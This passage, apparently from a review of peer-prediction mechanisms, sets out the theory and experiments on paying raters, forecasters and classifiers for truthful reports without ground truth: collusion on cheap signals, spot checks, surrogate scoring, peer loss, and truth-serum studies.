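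Everyone giving the same answer is a more practical concern, and one response is to make all equilibria pay the same. The Bayesian truth serum does this in a large group. The average prediction score is exactly the negative of the average information score, so the average respondent earns zero whatever people do. Colluding then brings no extra money, but it still saves the effort of finding out the answer.

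Kong and Schoenebeck go further with what they call the Disagreement Mechanism, which rewards a group for having informative differences of opinion:

1. Each rater reports her experience and predicts the reports of others.
2. The scorer rewards accurate predictions and penalises a rater if a peer gives the same report but a different prediction. Honest raters with a common prior never incur this penalty.
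3. The scorer divides the raters into two groups and subtracts each group's earnings from the other's, so that these payments always add up to zero.
4. Each rater also receives a bonus that depends only on two other raters. If their reports differ, the bonus grows with the distance between their predictions. If their reports are the same, any distance between their predictions reduces it.

Steps 1 and 2 make honesty an equilibrium. A rater can't influence the bonus, so it doesn't change her incentives, but it determines how much the group earns in each equilibrium. In the rating example, honest raters receive an average bonus of 0.0125. If everyone says "high", nobody disagrees and the bonus is zero. Other ways of mixing up the reports also reduce the bonus, because they bring the predictions closer together.

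Honesty therefore pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except those in which they all relabel the answers in the same way, which pay the same. Raters can sometimes earn more by using different strategies from one another. For instance, if the number of raters equals the number of possible answers, each rater can always give a different answer. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the possible gain from using different strategies shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

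### Cheap features and trusted graders

None of these methods deals with the colour of the box. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this is a general problem, because people can nearly always observe more than one thing. A student can judge an essay by its length, formatting or grammatical mistakes without reading it properly, and a reviewer can rate a restaurant's decor without eating there.

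In the model, each agent can observe two signals. One takes effort to observe and is related to the item's quality. The other takes no effort, and in the simplest case it is unrelated to quality and looks the same to everyone. The scorer doesn't know how the first signal is distributed, so the payment rule has to work for any distribution.

Gao and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are situations in which all agents would be better off reporting the low-effort signal. For example, if the low-effort signal follows exactly the same statistical pattern as the high-effort one, the rule has to pay the same for both, and agents who report the low-effort signal save the extra work.

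The Disagreement Mechanism can also pay raters more for reporting some other feature of a text than for rating it honestly. It pays no bonus if they report a colour that everyone sees the same way, because their reports never differ. But suppose they report whether the text looks tidy, half of all texts are tidy, and each rater independently misjudges tidiness 10% of the time. They then earn an average bonus of 0.083, compared with 0.0125 for honest reports in the rating example.

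A scorer can break this coordination by sometimes asking a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes in which the scorer checks a share p of the reports against the trusted grader's. The simple scheme pays a fixed amount for all other reports, while the combined scheme pays for them according to a peer-prediction rule.

The combined scheme can need many more checks, even though it uses more information. The rating example shows why. Suppose trying a product takes 1 unit of effort, the trusted grader's experience is as noisy as anyone else's, and the scorer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with all payments multiplied by 50. Honest reports then earn an average of 4 when compared with the trusted grader's, and reports of the colour earn 0.

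- Under the simple scheme, a rater gains 4p by trying the product, so she does so if p is above 25%, whatever her peers do.
- Under the combined scheme, honest raters earn 4 − 1 = 3. If everyone reports the colour, each earns 25 for every unchecked report, or 25 × (1 − p) on average. Honesty pays better only if p is above 88%.

The peer comparison makes things worse here because it rewards raters for coordinating on the colour, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

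The general theorem applies if reporting the cheap signal would be an equilibrium that pays everyone better than honesty when effort is free and the scorer makes no checks. Under that condition, the combined scheme never needs fewer checks than the simple one, whatever the actual cost of effort. Gao and colleagues show that every rule they knew of that works without the prior meets this condition, at least when the cheap signal is equally likely to be any of the possible reports. For rules that also require predictions, their proof assumes a scoring rule that treats all answers alike.

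The comparison assumes that the trusted grader checks every agent with the same probability. A scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues arranges students in layers. The teacher checks only the top layer, and each layer below is compared with the one above it. Students in the second layer expect the top layer to be honest, so they are honest too, and so on down. This makes honesty the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

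### How many checks is a peer worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that the scorer can't change the size of the payments. In the example above, payments ten times as large would let the simple scheme work with checks on only 2.5% of reports, so the minimum number of checks is not very informative by itself. In the combined scheme, though, the scorer would still need to check 84% of reports if it raised the peer payments by the same factor. A teacher who rewards reports with grades also has little room to make the rewards larger.

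Xu and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes much of what it proves. If effort were free, even a tiny chance of a check would make honesty worthwhile. The theorem's condition requires peer comparison to fail in that case too, so it covers only rules that can't replace that tiny chance of a check. But they accept that the condition may hold for many real tasks. For example, people who label language models' answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

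"Spot Check Equivalence: An Interpretable Metric for Information Elicitation Mechanisms" proposes measuring a payment rule by the share of tasks that a scorer would have to check against the truth to motivate agents equally well. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as knowing every answer.

To estimate this value, they simulated 50 agents who each labelled 50 items, with error rates taken from a real four-class labelling task. A tournament paid each agent according to how many others it outscored. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, Correlated Agreement was worth slightly less than checking half of the items, and the simple agreement payment was worth more than checking 60%. All the peer rules did badly when effort was low because the peers' reports were then mostly noise. The determinant rule also did badly because its scores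 vary so much.

These figures are encouraging, but the simulation addresses a narrower question than the one Gao and colleagues asked. The simulated agents always report what they see, and those who make no effort guess independently, so they have no colour or essay length to coordinate on. This is why the agreement payment can do so well in the simulation even though it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer.

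The results may also depend on the setting. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) tested how closely scores in peer assessment follow the quality of each agent's reports. Most general-purpose scoring rules did not clearly beat simple baselines, although adding a statistical model of the graders improved some of the rules.

Xu and colleagues describe a later rule by Kong and Schoenebeck, meant to make low-effort signals less attractive to report. It is for cases where agents who make more effort also know what the less diligent ones see. A grader who has read an essay, for instance, also knows how long it is. The rule pays such agents for correctly predicting the low-effort signals that others report. But a scorer can't take for granted that the more diligent agents know what the others see.

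### Learning by trial and error

Agents won't necessarily reach a false equilibrium just because it pays better. They may never discuss their strategies and simply repeat whatever has paid well. In that case, whether they reach it depends partly on how many agents have to misreport before others gain by doing the same.

Under the forecast rule, honesty loses its advantage once more than 19.5% of raters always say "high". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who always says "high" earns zero on average. If her peers are either honest or give constant answers, an honest rater earns 0.08 times the share who are honest, so honesty pays better as long as at least one peer is honest. But honesty also requires the effort of trying the product, and with the payments from the spot-checking example, that is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of her peers are honest.

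Frongillo and colleagues report a similar difference in simulations by Shnayder and colleagues, in which successful strategies spread through populations. Honesty was less robust under the agreement payment than under rules that compare several tasks.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who rate one item after another. Each can report honestly, report the opposite rating, always say "high" or always say "low". The scorer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the peer's report on the previous item as the comparison. The agents track what each option would have earned so far and tend to choose the one with the highest total.

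An agent who always gives the same answer can't build up a high total under this rule. If she always says "high", she gains 1 when her peer says "high" and loses 1 in the next round for that same report. The gains and losses cancel except in the first and last rounds, so her total stays between −1 and 1.

In every round, swapping the labels earns exactly the opposite of what honesty would earn. If one agent is honest and the other swaps, both lose on average, and eventually one of them changes. If both are honest or both swap, their totals grow and they become increasingly likely to continue. Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agents eventually settle into both being honest or both swapping.

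The proof assumes that two good experiences are more likely than either mixed combination, and that two bad ones are too. The rating example narrowly violates this assumption, because two bad experiences have probability 0.1625 and each mixed combination has probability 0.1875. Feng and colleagues also had to correct the theorem after publication, and it now requires the chance of trying another option to fall quickly enough as the best option's lead grows. Otherwise the agents become honest almost all the time but may never entirely stop misreporting.

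The simulations add little support. Feng and colleagues counted agents as having converged even if both always gave the same answer, and the signals they used don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, as they now acknowledge.

A weaker assumption about learning, that agents have no regret, would not guarantee honesty. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no single option would have earned her noticeably more per round than what she did. Feng and colleagues prove that for any rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, two agents can satisfy this condition without becoming honest, by agreeing in advance on a sequence of "high" and "low" answers and following it whatever they observe.

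The positive result also depends on the agents having only four options. If they could learn to report the colour of the box too, they would earn an average of 0.50 per round once both did so, and neither would have a reason to go back to trying the product.

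## When does agreement with peers show that an answer is correct?

A payment rule can make honesty an agent's best strategy and still give the less accurate of two agents the higher score. Honesty is the best strategy when an agent's truthful report has a higher expected score than any other report it could make. This doesn't ensure that more accurate agents outscore less accurate ones, because agents' scores can differ for reasons unrelated to how often they are right.

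Suppose an expert always recognises a product's quality, but her peer tries only a quarter of the products and guesses the rest. In the rating example, the expert earns an average of 0.05 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. An ordinary rater with an ordinary peer earns 0.08, although she is right only 70% of the time. Both raters do best by reporting honestly. As Liu and Chen put it, the score measures how an agent's reports correlate with those of others, which is different from the quality of the agent's reports.

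Comparing everyone with the same peers would solve this problem, but luck also matters. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* points out that a student who gets an A with probability 80% and an F with probability 20% has not received a B, even if the grade is fair on average. In its simulations, students graded four submissions per assignment. When everyone was honest, one of the best measures of a grader's accuracy was how far her grades were from the average grades from all four graders. But this measure also rewarded students who moved the grades they gave towards the class average. A rule that used a statistical model of the graders left almost nothing to gain from any manipulation tested, but it measured accuracy less well.

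### Correcting for a peer's errors

A scorer who knows how often peers err in each class can turn the peers' reports into an unbiased estimate of accuracy. If the scorer instead treats a peer's report as the truth and applies a proper scoring rule, a rater with a bad experience would state a probability of 0.464 for Low, the chance that her peer reports "low", when her real belief is 0.786. Forecasters face a similar problem when they check predictions against imperfect measurements. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns that measurement errors can make the wrong forecast look best.

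Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, change the payments instead. Let S(High) and S(Low) be what the scorer would pay for a given report if the product turned out to be High or Low. The scorer looks for a payment x when the peer says "high" and a payment w when he says "low" that have the right average in both classes:

0.85x + 0.15w = S(High)
0.45x + 0.55w = S(Low).

Write e_H for the share of High products that the peer calls "low" (0.15) and e_L for the share of Low products that he calls "high" (0.45). The solution is

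x = [(1 − e_L) S(High) − e_H S(Low)] / (1 − e_H − e_L)
w = [(1 − e_H) S(Low) − e_L S(High)] / (1 − e_H − e_L).

If a correct report should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, the payments in the rating example are:

| | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "high" | 1.375 | −1.125 |
| Rater reports "low" | −0.375 | 2.125 |

Matching on "low" pays more than matching on "high" because raters seldom call a High product "low". After a bad experience, the rater expects

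"low": 0.464 × 2.125 − 0.536 × 0.375 ≈ 0.786
"high": 0.536 × 1.375 − 0.464 × 1.125 ≈ 0.214.

These are the amounts she would expect if the scorer knew the truth. The correction also fixes the incentive for the expert inspector whose peers often overlook a fault. When she sees a fault, she now expects 1 for reporting it and 0 for denying it.

The formula also works for forecasts, since S can be any proper scoring rule. Peers don't have to be honest, because the error rates describe what they report. If half of the raters with bad experiences switch to "high", e_H falls to 0.075 and e_L rises to 0.725. After the scorer recalculates the payments, the rater still expects 0.786 for "low" and 0.214 for "high". The formula fails only if the two error rates sum to 1, because the peer is then equally likely to say "high" in both classes.

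The correction makes an honest rater's individual scores vary much more than they would if the scorer knew the truth, although their average is still 0.70, which is her accuracy. To estimate her accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the scorer needs about 550 products instead of 84.

### Estimating the error rates from reports

Scorers rarely know the error rates, but Liu and colleagues show how to infer them from the way reports coincide. Take the lopsided market, where 90% of products are High. The scorer collects honest reports on many products and finds that a single rater says "high" 81% of the time, two raters of the same product both say "high" 67.05% of the time, and three all do so 56.18% of the time. Let p be the share of High products, and let h and l be the chances of a "high" report for a High and a Low product. If errors are conditionally independent,

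p h + (1 − p) l = 0.81
p h² + (1 − p) l² = 0.6705
p h³ + (1 − p) l³ = 0.5618.

One solution is the true one, with p = 0.9, h = 0.85 and l = 0.45. The other has p = 0.1, h = 0.45 and l = 0.85, and describes a market where most products are Low and everyone swaps the labels. The scorer can't tell these apart from any set of reports, for the same reason that a scorer without the prior can't rule out swapped labels. To choose between them, the scorer needs to know in advance only whether more than half of the products are High. Comparing four or more reports at a time gives the scorer no further information.

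This bit doesn't help in the original rating example, because half of the products are High in both solutions. Liu and Chen suggest unbalancing such a collection by adding items whose class the scorer already knows. A scorer could also assume that raters don't swap the labels.

When agents report probabilities, the scorer first turns the peer's forecast into a single answer at random, so a forecast of 0.7 for High becomes "high" with probability 0.7. To score each agent, the scorer estimates the error rates only from other agents' reports, so no agent can influence the formula for her own score. With enough agents and tasks, honesty is a dominant strategy and the average score approaches what it would be if the scorer knew the truth.

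The number of products needed can be large. In the lopsided market, the calculation depends on the difference between 0.6705 and 0.81², which is only 0.0144. With 100 products and two raters for each, the standard error of this difference is about 0.017. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the difference would take roughly 14,000 products.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human predictions whose correct answers were known. Seven contained forecasts about subjects such as geopolitics, and the other seven came from the data of Prelec and colleagues. The forecasters' estimated scores correlated above 0.8 with their true scores in nine of the 14 sets, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. The next-best method, which *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) also describes, scores forecasts against a stand-in for the truth without correcting for its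 errors. It reached that level in at most six sets, while the determinant rule did so in at most two and Correlated Agreement in none. These other peer-prediction rules were not designed to recover true scores. All the methods did about equally well when the true score depended only on how each forecaster ranked the questions.

The estimates were most accurate for good forecasters. On a quadratic scale where 0 is perfect and higher is worse, estimated scores rose by only about 0.79 for each point of the true score, so poor forecasters looked better than they were. The data also provide little evidence about incentives, because other projects had collected the predictions without paying people by this rule. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes an attempt to use surrogate scoring in practice, with forecasts about scientific claims that may never be tested. When combining predictions, it gives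 more weight to those with better surrogate scores.

### When the more accurate classifier scores higher

Even without a correction, a higher score can indicate higher accuracy under certain conditions. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, study a company that collects classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) from users who trained them on private data. The company has test images but no correct labels for them. It can treat each classifier as an agent and use Correlated Agreement to score its answers against another classifier's. In the two-class cases the paper analyses, this rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

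Liu and Wei say that peer prediction doesn't reward accuracy in general. They prove that it does so for two classes if three conditions hold:

- Both classes are equally common.
- The classifiers' errors are conditionally independent.
- Both classifiers are informative, meaning that their error rates in the two classes add up to less than 1.

The proof shows that replacing the truth with a peer only shrinks the average score:

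score against the peer = (1 − e_H − e_L) × score against the truth.

With balanced classes, the score against the truth is accuracy minus one half. An honest rater in the rating example therefore earns 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.08, and an expert with the same peer earns 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. These scores rank the two raters correctly even if the scorer doesn't know the factor of 0.40.

With unbalanced classes, the score still follows the sum of an agent's two error rates, but accuracy gives more weight to errors in the common class. In the lopsided market, with ordinary honest peers, the two measures can rank raters in opposite orders:

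| Rater | Accuracy | Sum of error rates | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports her experience honestly | 82% | 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60 | 0.029 |
| Recognises 98% of High and 30% of Low products | 91.2% | 0.02 + 0.70 = 0.72 | 0.020 |
| Always says "high" | 90% | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

The least accurate rater earns the most. A scorer looking for bad products may well prefer this ranking by earnings, since the rater who always says "high" never finds one. But someone who wants the fewest wrong labels would choose the wrong rater if they picked the top earner.

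The theorem also applies only when classifiers are scored against the same peer. Two classifiers scored against each other receive the same average score however much their accuracy differs, because the rule treats both sides alike. Ranking them requires scoring both against a third classifier.

Liu and Wei also ask how many hostile peers the rule can tolerate. If the hostile agents are no better informed than the honest ones, the worst they can do is swap the labels, and an agent still does better by reporting honestly as long as less than half of the population is hostile. If the honest peers are ordinary raters and the hostile ones always know the true class and report the opposite, an agent does better by reporting honestly only while fewer than 29% are hostile.

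### Training a classifier on noisy labels

The subtraction that removes the reward for constant answers can also help train a classifier. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a penalty for predictions that differ from the labels. If many labels are wrong, the classifier learns some of the errors too. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, treat the labels as reports from an unreliable peer and calculate the loss in three steps:

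1. Take the usual penalty for the prediction on one item, compared with that item's label.
2. Pick two other items at random, and calculate the penalty for the prediction on one compared with the label of the other.
3. Subtract the second penalty from the first.

This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the sign reversed. On average, the result for noisy labels is 1 − e_H − e_L times the result for correct labels, so the same classifier minimises both, and the developer doesn't need to know the error rates. With balanced classes and a penalty of 1 for each error, that classifier is also the most accurate one available.

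With unbalanced classes, peer loss minimises the sum of the two error rates, as in the table above. Liu and Guo therefore multiply the subtracted penalty by a weight. The same adjustment works for payments: in the lopsided market, a weight of about 0.48 makes Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule reward whichever class the rater thinks more likely. A weight of 0 gives the agreement payment, and 1 gives the original rule. If peers err equally often in both classes, the correct weight is 0. In other unbalanced cases, developers again need the error rates to calculate the weight, though they can also tune it by trial.

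In their experiments, Liu and Guo deliberately changed labels in ten small public datasets. With 40% of the labels wrong in each class of one balanced dataset, peer loss was 81.9% accurate, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 75.4% for a correction that used the true error rates. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where peer loss reached 83.8% and ordinary training 82.1% with 40% of labels wrong. Peer loss also did much worse than other methods in some comparisons, reaching 67.2% on one unbalanced dataset where a rival method reached 86.0%.

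These results date from 2020 and don't show how peer loss compares with newer methods. Liu and Wei built on peer loss the same year to design payments for classifiers that give probabilities. The guarantee for peer loss assumes that every item in a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. Human labellers make more mistakes on difficult items, but Liu and Guo left error rates that vary by item for later work.

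### How much a matching answer proves

Agreement on a single item is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if peers would be unlikely to give the same answer when it is false. In the rating example, if two honest raters both say "low", the product is Low with probability 0.931, but if both say "high", it is High with probability only 0.781, because Low products often please people too. Five independent "high" reports raise that probability to 0.96.

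A majority of independent judges can favour the answer that is less likely to be correct, as with the inspectors who overlook faults. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, imagines three judges of a debate between students from Harvard and a team of prison inmates. Each judge favours Harvard with probability 0.4 when Harvard is better, and favours the inmates with probability 0.9 when they are better. A two-to-one vote for the inmates has probability 0.243 if the inmates are better and 0.432 if Harvard is better. If each team was equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that the inmates are better after this vote is only 0.36.

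A scorer who doesn't know the judges' bias can't make this calculation from the votes alone. Riley finds that adding the judges' predictions, as the surprisingly popular rule does, doesn't improve on majority voting if every judge wants their own side to win and the rule treats both teams and all judges alike. If half of the judges are honest, a rule that also uses the median prediction makes 25% to 50% fewer mistakes.

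### Errors that agents share

Five matching reports provide no more evidence than one if they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people read one customer's review of a good experience and all report "high" without trying the product. The probability that the product is High is 0.654, the same as after a single good experience. If the product is Low, the five reports still match but are wrong.

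Shared errors also mislead a scorer who corrects for error rates. Suppose 60% of products are High, and all raters of a product copy the same review, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the product is High. Then 54% of reports are "high", and any two or three raters of the same product all say "high" 54% of the time. From these reports, the method of Liu and colleagues gives an error rate of zero and a 54% share of High products. They exclude such cases by assuming conditional independence.

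Knowing the true error rates isn't enough either. In the rating example, a rater who copies her peer's report is right 70% of the time, but her average corrected score is 1.64. No accuracy can exceed 1, so the scorer would notice that something is wrong. If she copies him on only a fifth of the products and is otherwise honest, her average is 0.89, which looks like the score of a very good rater. In general,

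average corrected score = accuracy + 2C / (1 − e_H − e_L).

C is the covariance between the two raters' reports within a class, averaged over all products. Within a class, the covariance is the probability that both raters say "high" about a product, minus the probability that one does times the probability that the other does. C is zero when the reports are conditionally independent. The less informative the peer is, the more a small covariance distorts the score.

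This can give the expert the lowest score. In the earlier case, ordinary raters label 80% of the items in each class correctly and all make the same mistake on the other 20%. Each ordinary rater always matches her peer and gets an average corrected score of 1.33, while the expert, who is always right, gets 1. The expert still gains by lying on a misleading item, where the common mistake scores 1.33 and the correct answer scores −0.33.

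### What 90% agreement can mean

A scorer who doesn't know how an agent's errors are related to its peers' errors can only put limits on the agent's accuracy. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example with two equally common classes and human labels that are right 90% of the time in each class. A perfect classifier agrees with these labels on 90% of the items. A classifier that repeats all the human errors (10% of the items) and makes its own mistakes on another 10% also agrees with the labels on 90% of the items, but its accuracy is only 80%.

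With two classes, if the labels are right with probability a and a classifier agrees with them with probability g, the classifier's accuracy can be anywhere from a + g − 1 to 1 − |a − g|. In the rating example, two honest raters are each right 70% of the time and agree 62.5% of the time. A scorer who knew only one rater's accuracy and the rate of agreement could conclude only that the other rater's accuracy is between 32.5% and 92.5%.

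Assuming conditional independence reduces the range to a single number. In the example with 90% agreement, that number is 100%, the most favorable value possible. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption generally unsafe for comparing classifiers with people, because programs may rely on different features of an item than people do, or process them differently.

Low agreement can be misleading too. In another of their examples, a classifier that is right 99% of the time agrees with a single human rater on only 74% of items, because raters mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. It agrees with the majority label from five raters on 88% of items.

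Larger panels usually bring the score closer to the true accuracy, but they can reverse the order of two classifiers. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which some items are so difficult that only 54% of raters label them correctly:

| Compared with | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 74% | 64% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| The majority of three raters | 63.1% | 63.3% |

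The three-rater panel makes B look slightly better, although A is 10 percentage points more accurate. When there is no objective truth and raters have different views, the paper recommends scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results. When there is a truth but nobody can observe it, the paper finds no method that is justified in general.

A scorer who can check even some answers can measure shared errors. Among 100 Low products in the rating example, two independent raters would both be wrong about 20 times, but if one copies the other, both would be wrong about 45 times. The scorer can also use known answers to test whether peer scores follow accuracy on a task. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores that 12 language-model agents received from one another correlated at 0.904 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers. This is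 evidence that peer scores follow accuracy on those questions, but not on the study's open-ended tasks, which had no correct answers to compare.

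## What do people do when they are paid to match one another?

Peer-prediction rules usually have several equilibria, and theory alone doesn't settle which one people will reach. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled experiment on this question. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. A house is type A or type B with equal probability, and each child secretly receives one sweet from it. The sweet is an M&M with probability 0.2 at a type A house and 0.7 at a type B house. Otherwise, it is a gummy bear. A clown then asks the children what they received and pays each child based on everyone's answers.

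The story has the same structure as the rating example, with the house in place of the product's quality and the sweet in place of the rater's experience. But here each child thinks a peer is more likely than not to have the same sweet (the probability is 0.59 after an M&M and 0.66 after a gummy bear), so even a simple payment for agreement makes honesty an equilibrium.

Groups of three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the group's claims after each round. Each player earned $1 plus the average of her rewards, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50 per round. The instructions made clear that a false claim was an acceptable move, and players had to pass a quiz before they started. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, with about 100 games for each:

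| Reward per round | Average if all are honest | What players did | Games that became honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on "M&M", $1.20 for matching on "gummy bear", $0.10 or $0.30 otherwise | $0.91 | Everyone said "M&M" in 46% of games by the end | About 5% |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 otherwise | $0.98 | Everyone said "gummy bear" in 36% of games by the end | Under 4% |
| Four players, with no equilibrium in which all give the same answer | $0.90 | Over half of the players answered almost at random | None |
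| Four players, with only $0.15 each if all give the same answer | $0.50 | 26% of the players were always saying "M&M" by the end | None |

Under the first rule, a player who has a gummy bear and whose peers are honest can expect to earn $0.90 for reporting it and $0.57 for claiming an M&M. But once 21% of the players with gummy bears claim M&Ms, the rest of them gain by doing the same. A third of the players said "M&M" throughout the game, which was enough to make lying worthwhile for the others, and another third switched to saying it partway through.

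The second rule paid the same for both kinds of match, which only changed the answer players settled on. Gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets, and players said in the exit survey that they had noticed this and coordinated on "gummy bear".

The fourth rule paid players far more when everyone was honest than when everyone gave the same answer, but it gave some players almost no reason to be honest. With three honest peers, a player with a gummy bear expects $0.39 for reporting it and $0.37 for claiming an M&M. If a little over 5% of such players lie, lying pays more. The players earned an average of $0.57, more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

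Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people $0.90 per round whatever they said. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth. Pay may not explain the whole difference, because the people on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims.

Lehmann concludes that peer prediction made reports worse in this experiment, but he notes that the design favoured flat pay. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, so people paid a flat fee had nothing to gain by slacking. The same small groups also had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues accept both points and suggest reshuffling the groups after every round.

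### Telling people that honesty pays

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and experiments on it look more encouraging at first. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names, brands and technical terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken.

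In the first experiment, the third of the truth-serum group with the highest scores received $25 each. In the control group, a random third received the same amount. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The second experiment paid people for their score on each item and raised the bonus for claiming an item to 25 cents. The table shows how many of the invented items people claimed to recognise:

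| | Control | Control with bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum with bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bonus. It also worked better than a signed oath to tell the truth. In another experiment with 70 people and a bonus for claims, those who had signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth-serum group.

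The instructions, rather than the payment rule, may have made people more honest. Weaver and Prelec told the truth-serum groups that an MIT professor had invented the method, that the journal *Science* had published it and that honest people would score higher. They didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that it would work just as well if no one calculated the scores, as long as participants believed what they were told. He also objects that it is too strong to claim honest people will score higher, because honesty is only guaranteed to pay best if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. In one study he cites, honest participants did not maximise their expected payments.

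Weaver and Prelec tried to separate the effect of the payments from that of the message by giving 27 people the same questionnaire without explaining the payments or asking them to be honest. They saw what they earned after each item. Overall, they claimed 19% of the invented items, between the rates for the second experiment's control and truth-serum groups. In the last quarter of the survey, they claimed fewer invented items than either group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

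This is the best evidence that the payments themselves can change behaviour, but the sample is small and the task was easier than the theoretical problem. Weaver and Prelec fixed the payments in advance, using those from the second experiment, so people could learn from them as they would from an answer key, without having to think about what their peers would say.

The scores also depend on how honestly other people report. In the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had a bonus for claims but no truth serum. Claiming an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying it +0.08. The formula would have rewarded false claims because so many people exaggerated that these claims became surprisingly common.

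In a fifth experiment, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote reduced support to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with it on another task. People without practice could not have learned from the payments before they voted, so they could respond only to the instructions. "Yes" votes earned higher scores than "no" votes (0.35 against −0.10), so the truth serum moved people towards the answer that paid less.

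In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method on thousands of online workers. In one experiment, workers tossed a coin five times and earned a cent for every head they reported. In the control group of 2,032 workers, 57% of the reported tosses were heads. Another 1,822 workers read that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents extra. They reported 53% heads, so the excess over the expected 50% was less than half that of the control group.

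The theory gives no reason to expect the payment to have this effect. One person's coin toss reveals nothing about anyone else's, so no comparison with peers can make honesty strictly better than misreporting. The same is true for the owners whose products broke on a Monday or a Tuesday. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also expected others to report more, but this may only mean that people who exaggerate expect others to do the same.

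A second experiment with dice tested the message and the scores separately. Workers earned a cent for every point they reported, and honest reports would have included each number about equally often. One group of 1,010 workers received only the message and the promise of a bonus, while another 947 could also see the current score for each answer before choosing. Both groups were more honest than the control group, but the two groups' reports did not differ significantly. Frank and colleagues believe that visible scores help further, but they concede that the threat of an honesty test may explain the effect in the group that saw no scores. Higher pay doesn't seem to explain it, since raising the control group's pay to the same expected level did not make people more honest.

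The message may have little effect when people have no particular reason to lie. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier finding by Schoenegger that the truth serum changes how people answer philosophical questions, such as whether torture can be morally permissible. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The plan was to recruit 700 people in Britain and divide them equally among four groups:

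- a fixed payment of £1.15
- the same payment with the truth serum and its bonus
- a bonus of the same size without the truth serum
- the truth serum's prediction questions without a bonus

The truth-serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the fixed-payment group's. Schoenegger and Verheyen take this as evidence that any effect is no larger than what statisticians conventionally call small. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, which would make the truth serum's effects harder to interpret in other studies too. Nobody knows the honest answers to these questions, so the study could detect whether answers changed but not whether they improved.

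Other studies in Lehmann's review fit this pattern. In one, the truth serum made no difference to what people said about their health, well-being and language skills, but it made them slightly less likely to keep an answer the survey had preselected. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) included the truth serum among 14 ways of motivating online raters, along with rewards for agreement and penalties for disagreement. According to Lehmann, raters who read about the truth serum were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule. He concludes that the message improves accuracy slightly but reliably, and that most of these studies provide little evidence about the payment rule itself. He also warns that people may stop trusting researchers who use the message too often.

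### Predicting another group's forecast

Forecasting takes more effort than reporting a sweet, so payments can help more. Lehmann describes an approach by Karger and colleagues (2021) called reciprocal scoring. The scorer divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. This pays groups for agreeing with each other, but a group's median is often more accurate than any one member's forecast, so trying to predict it can bring people closer to the truth.

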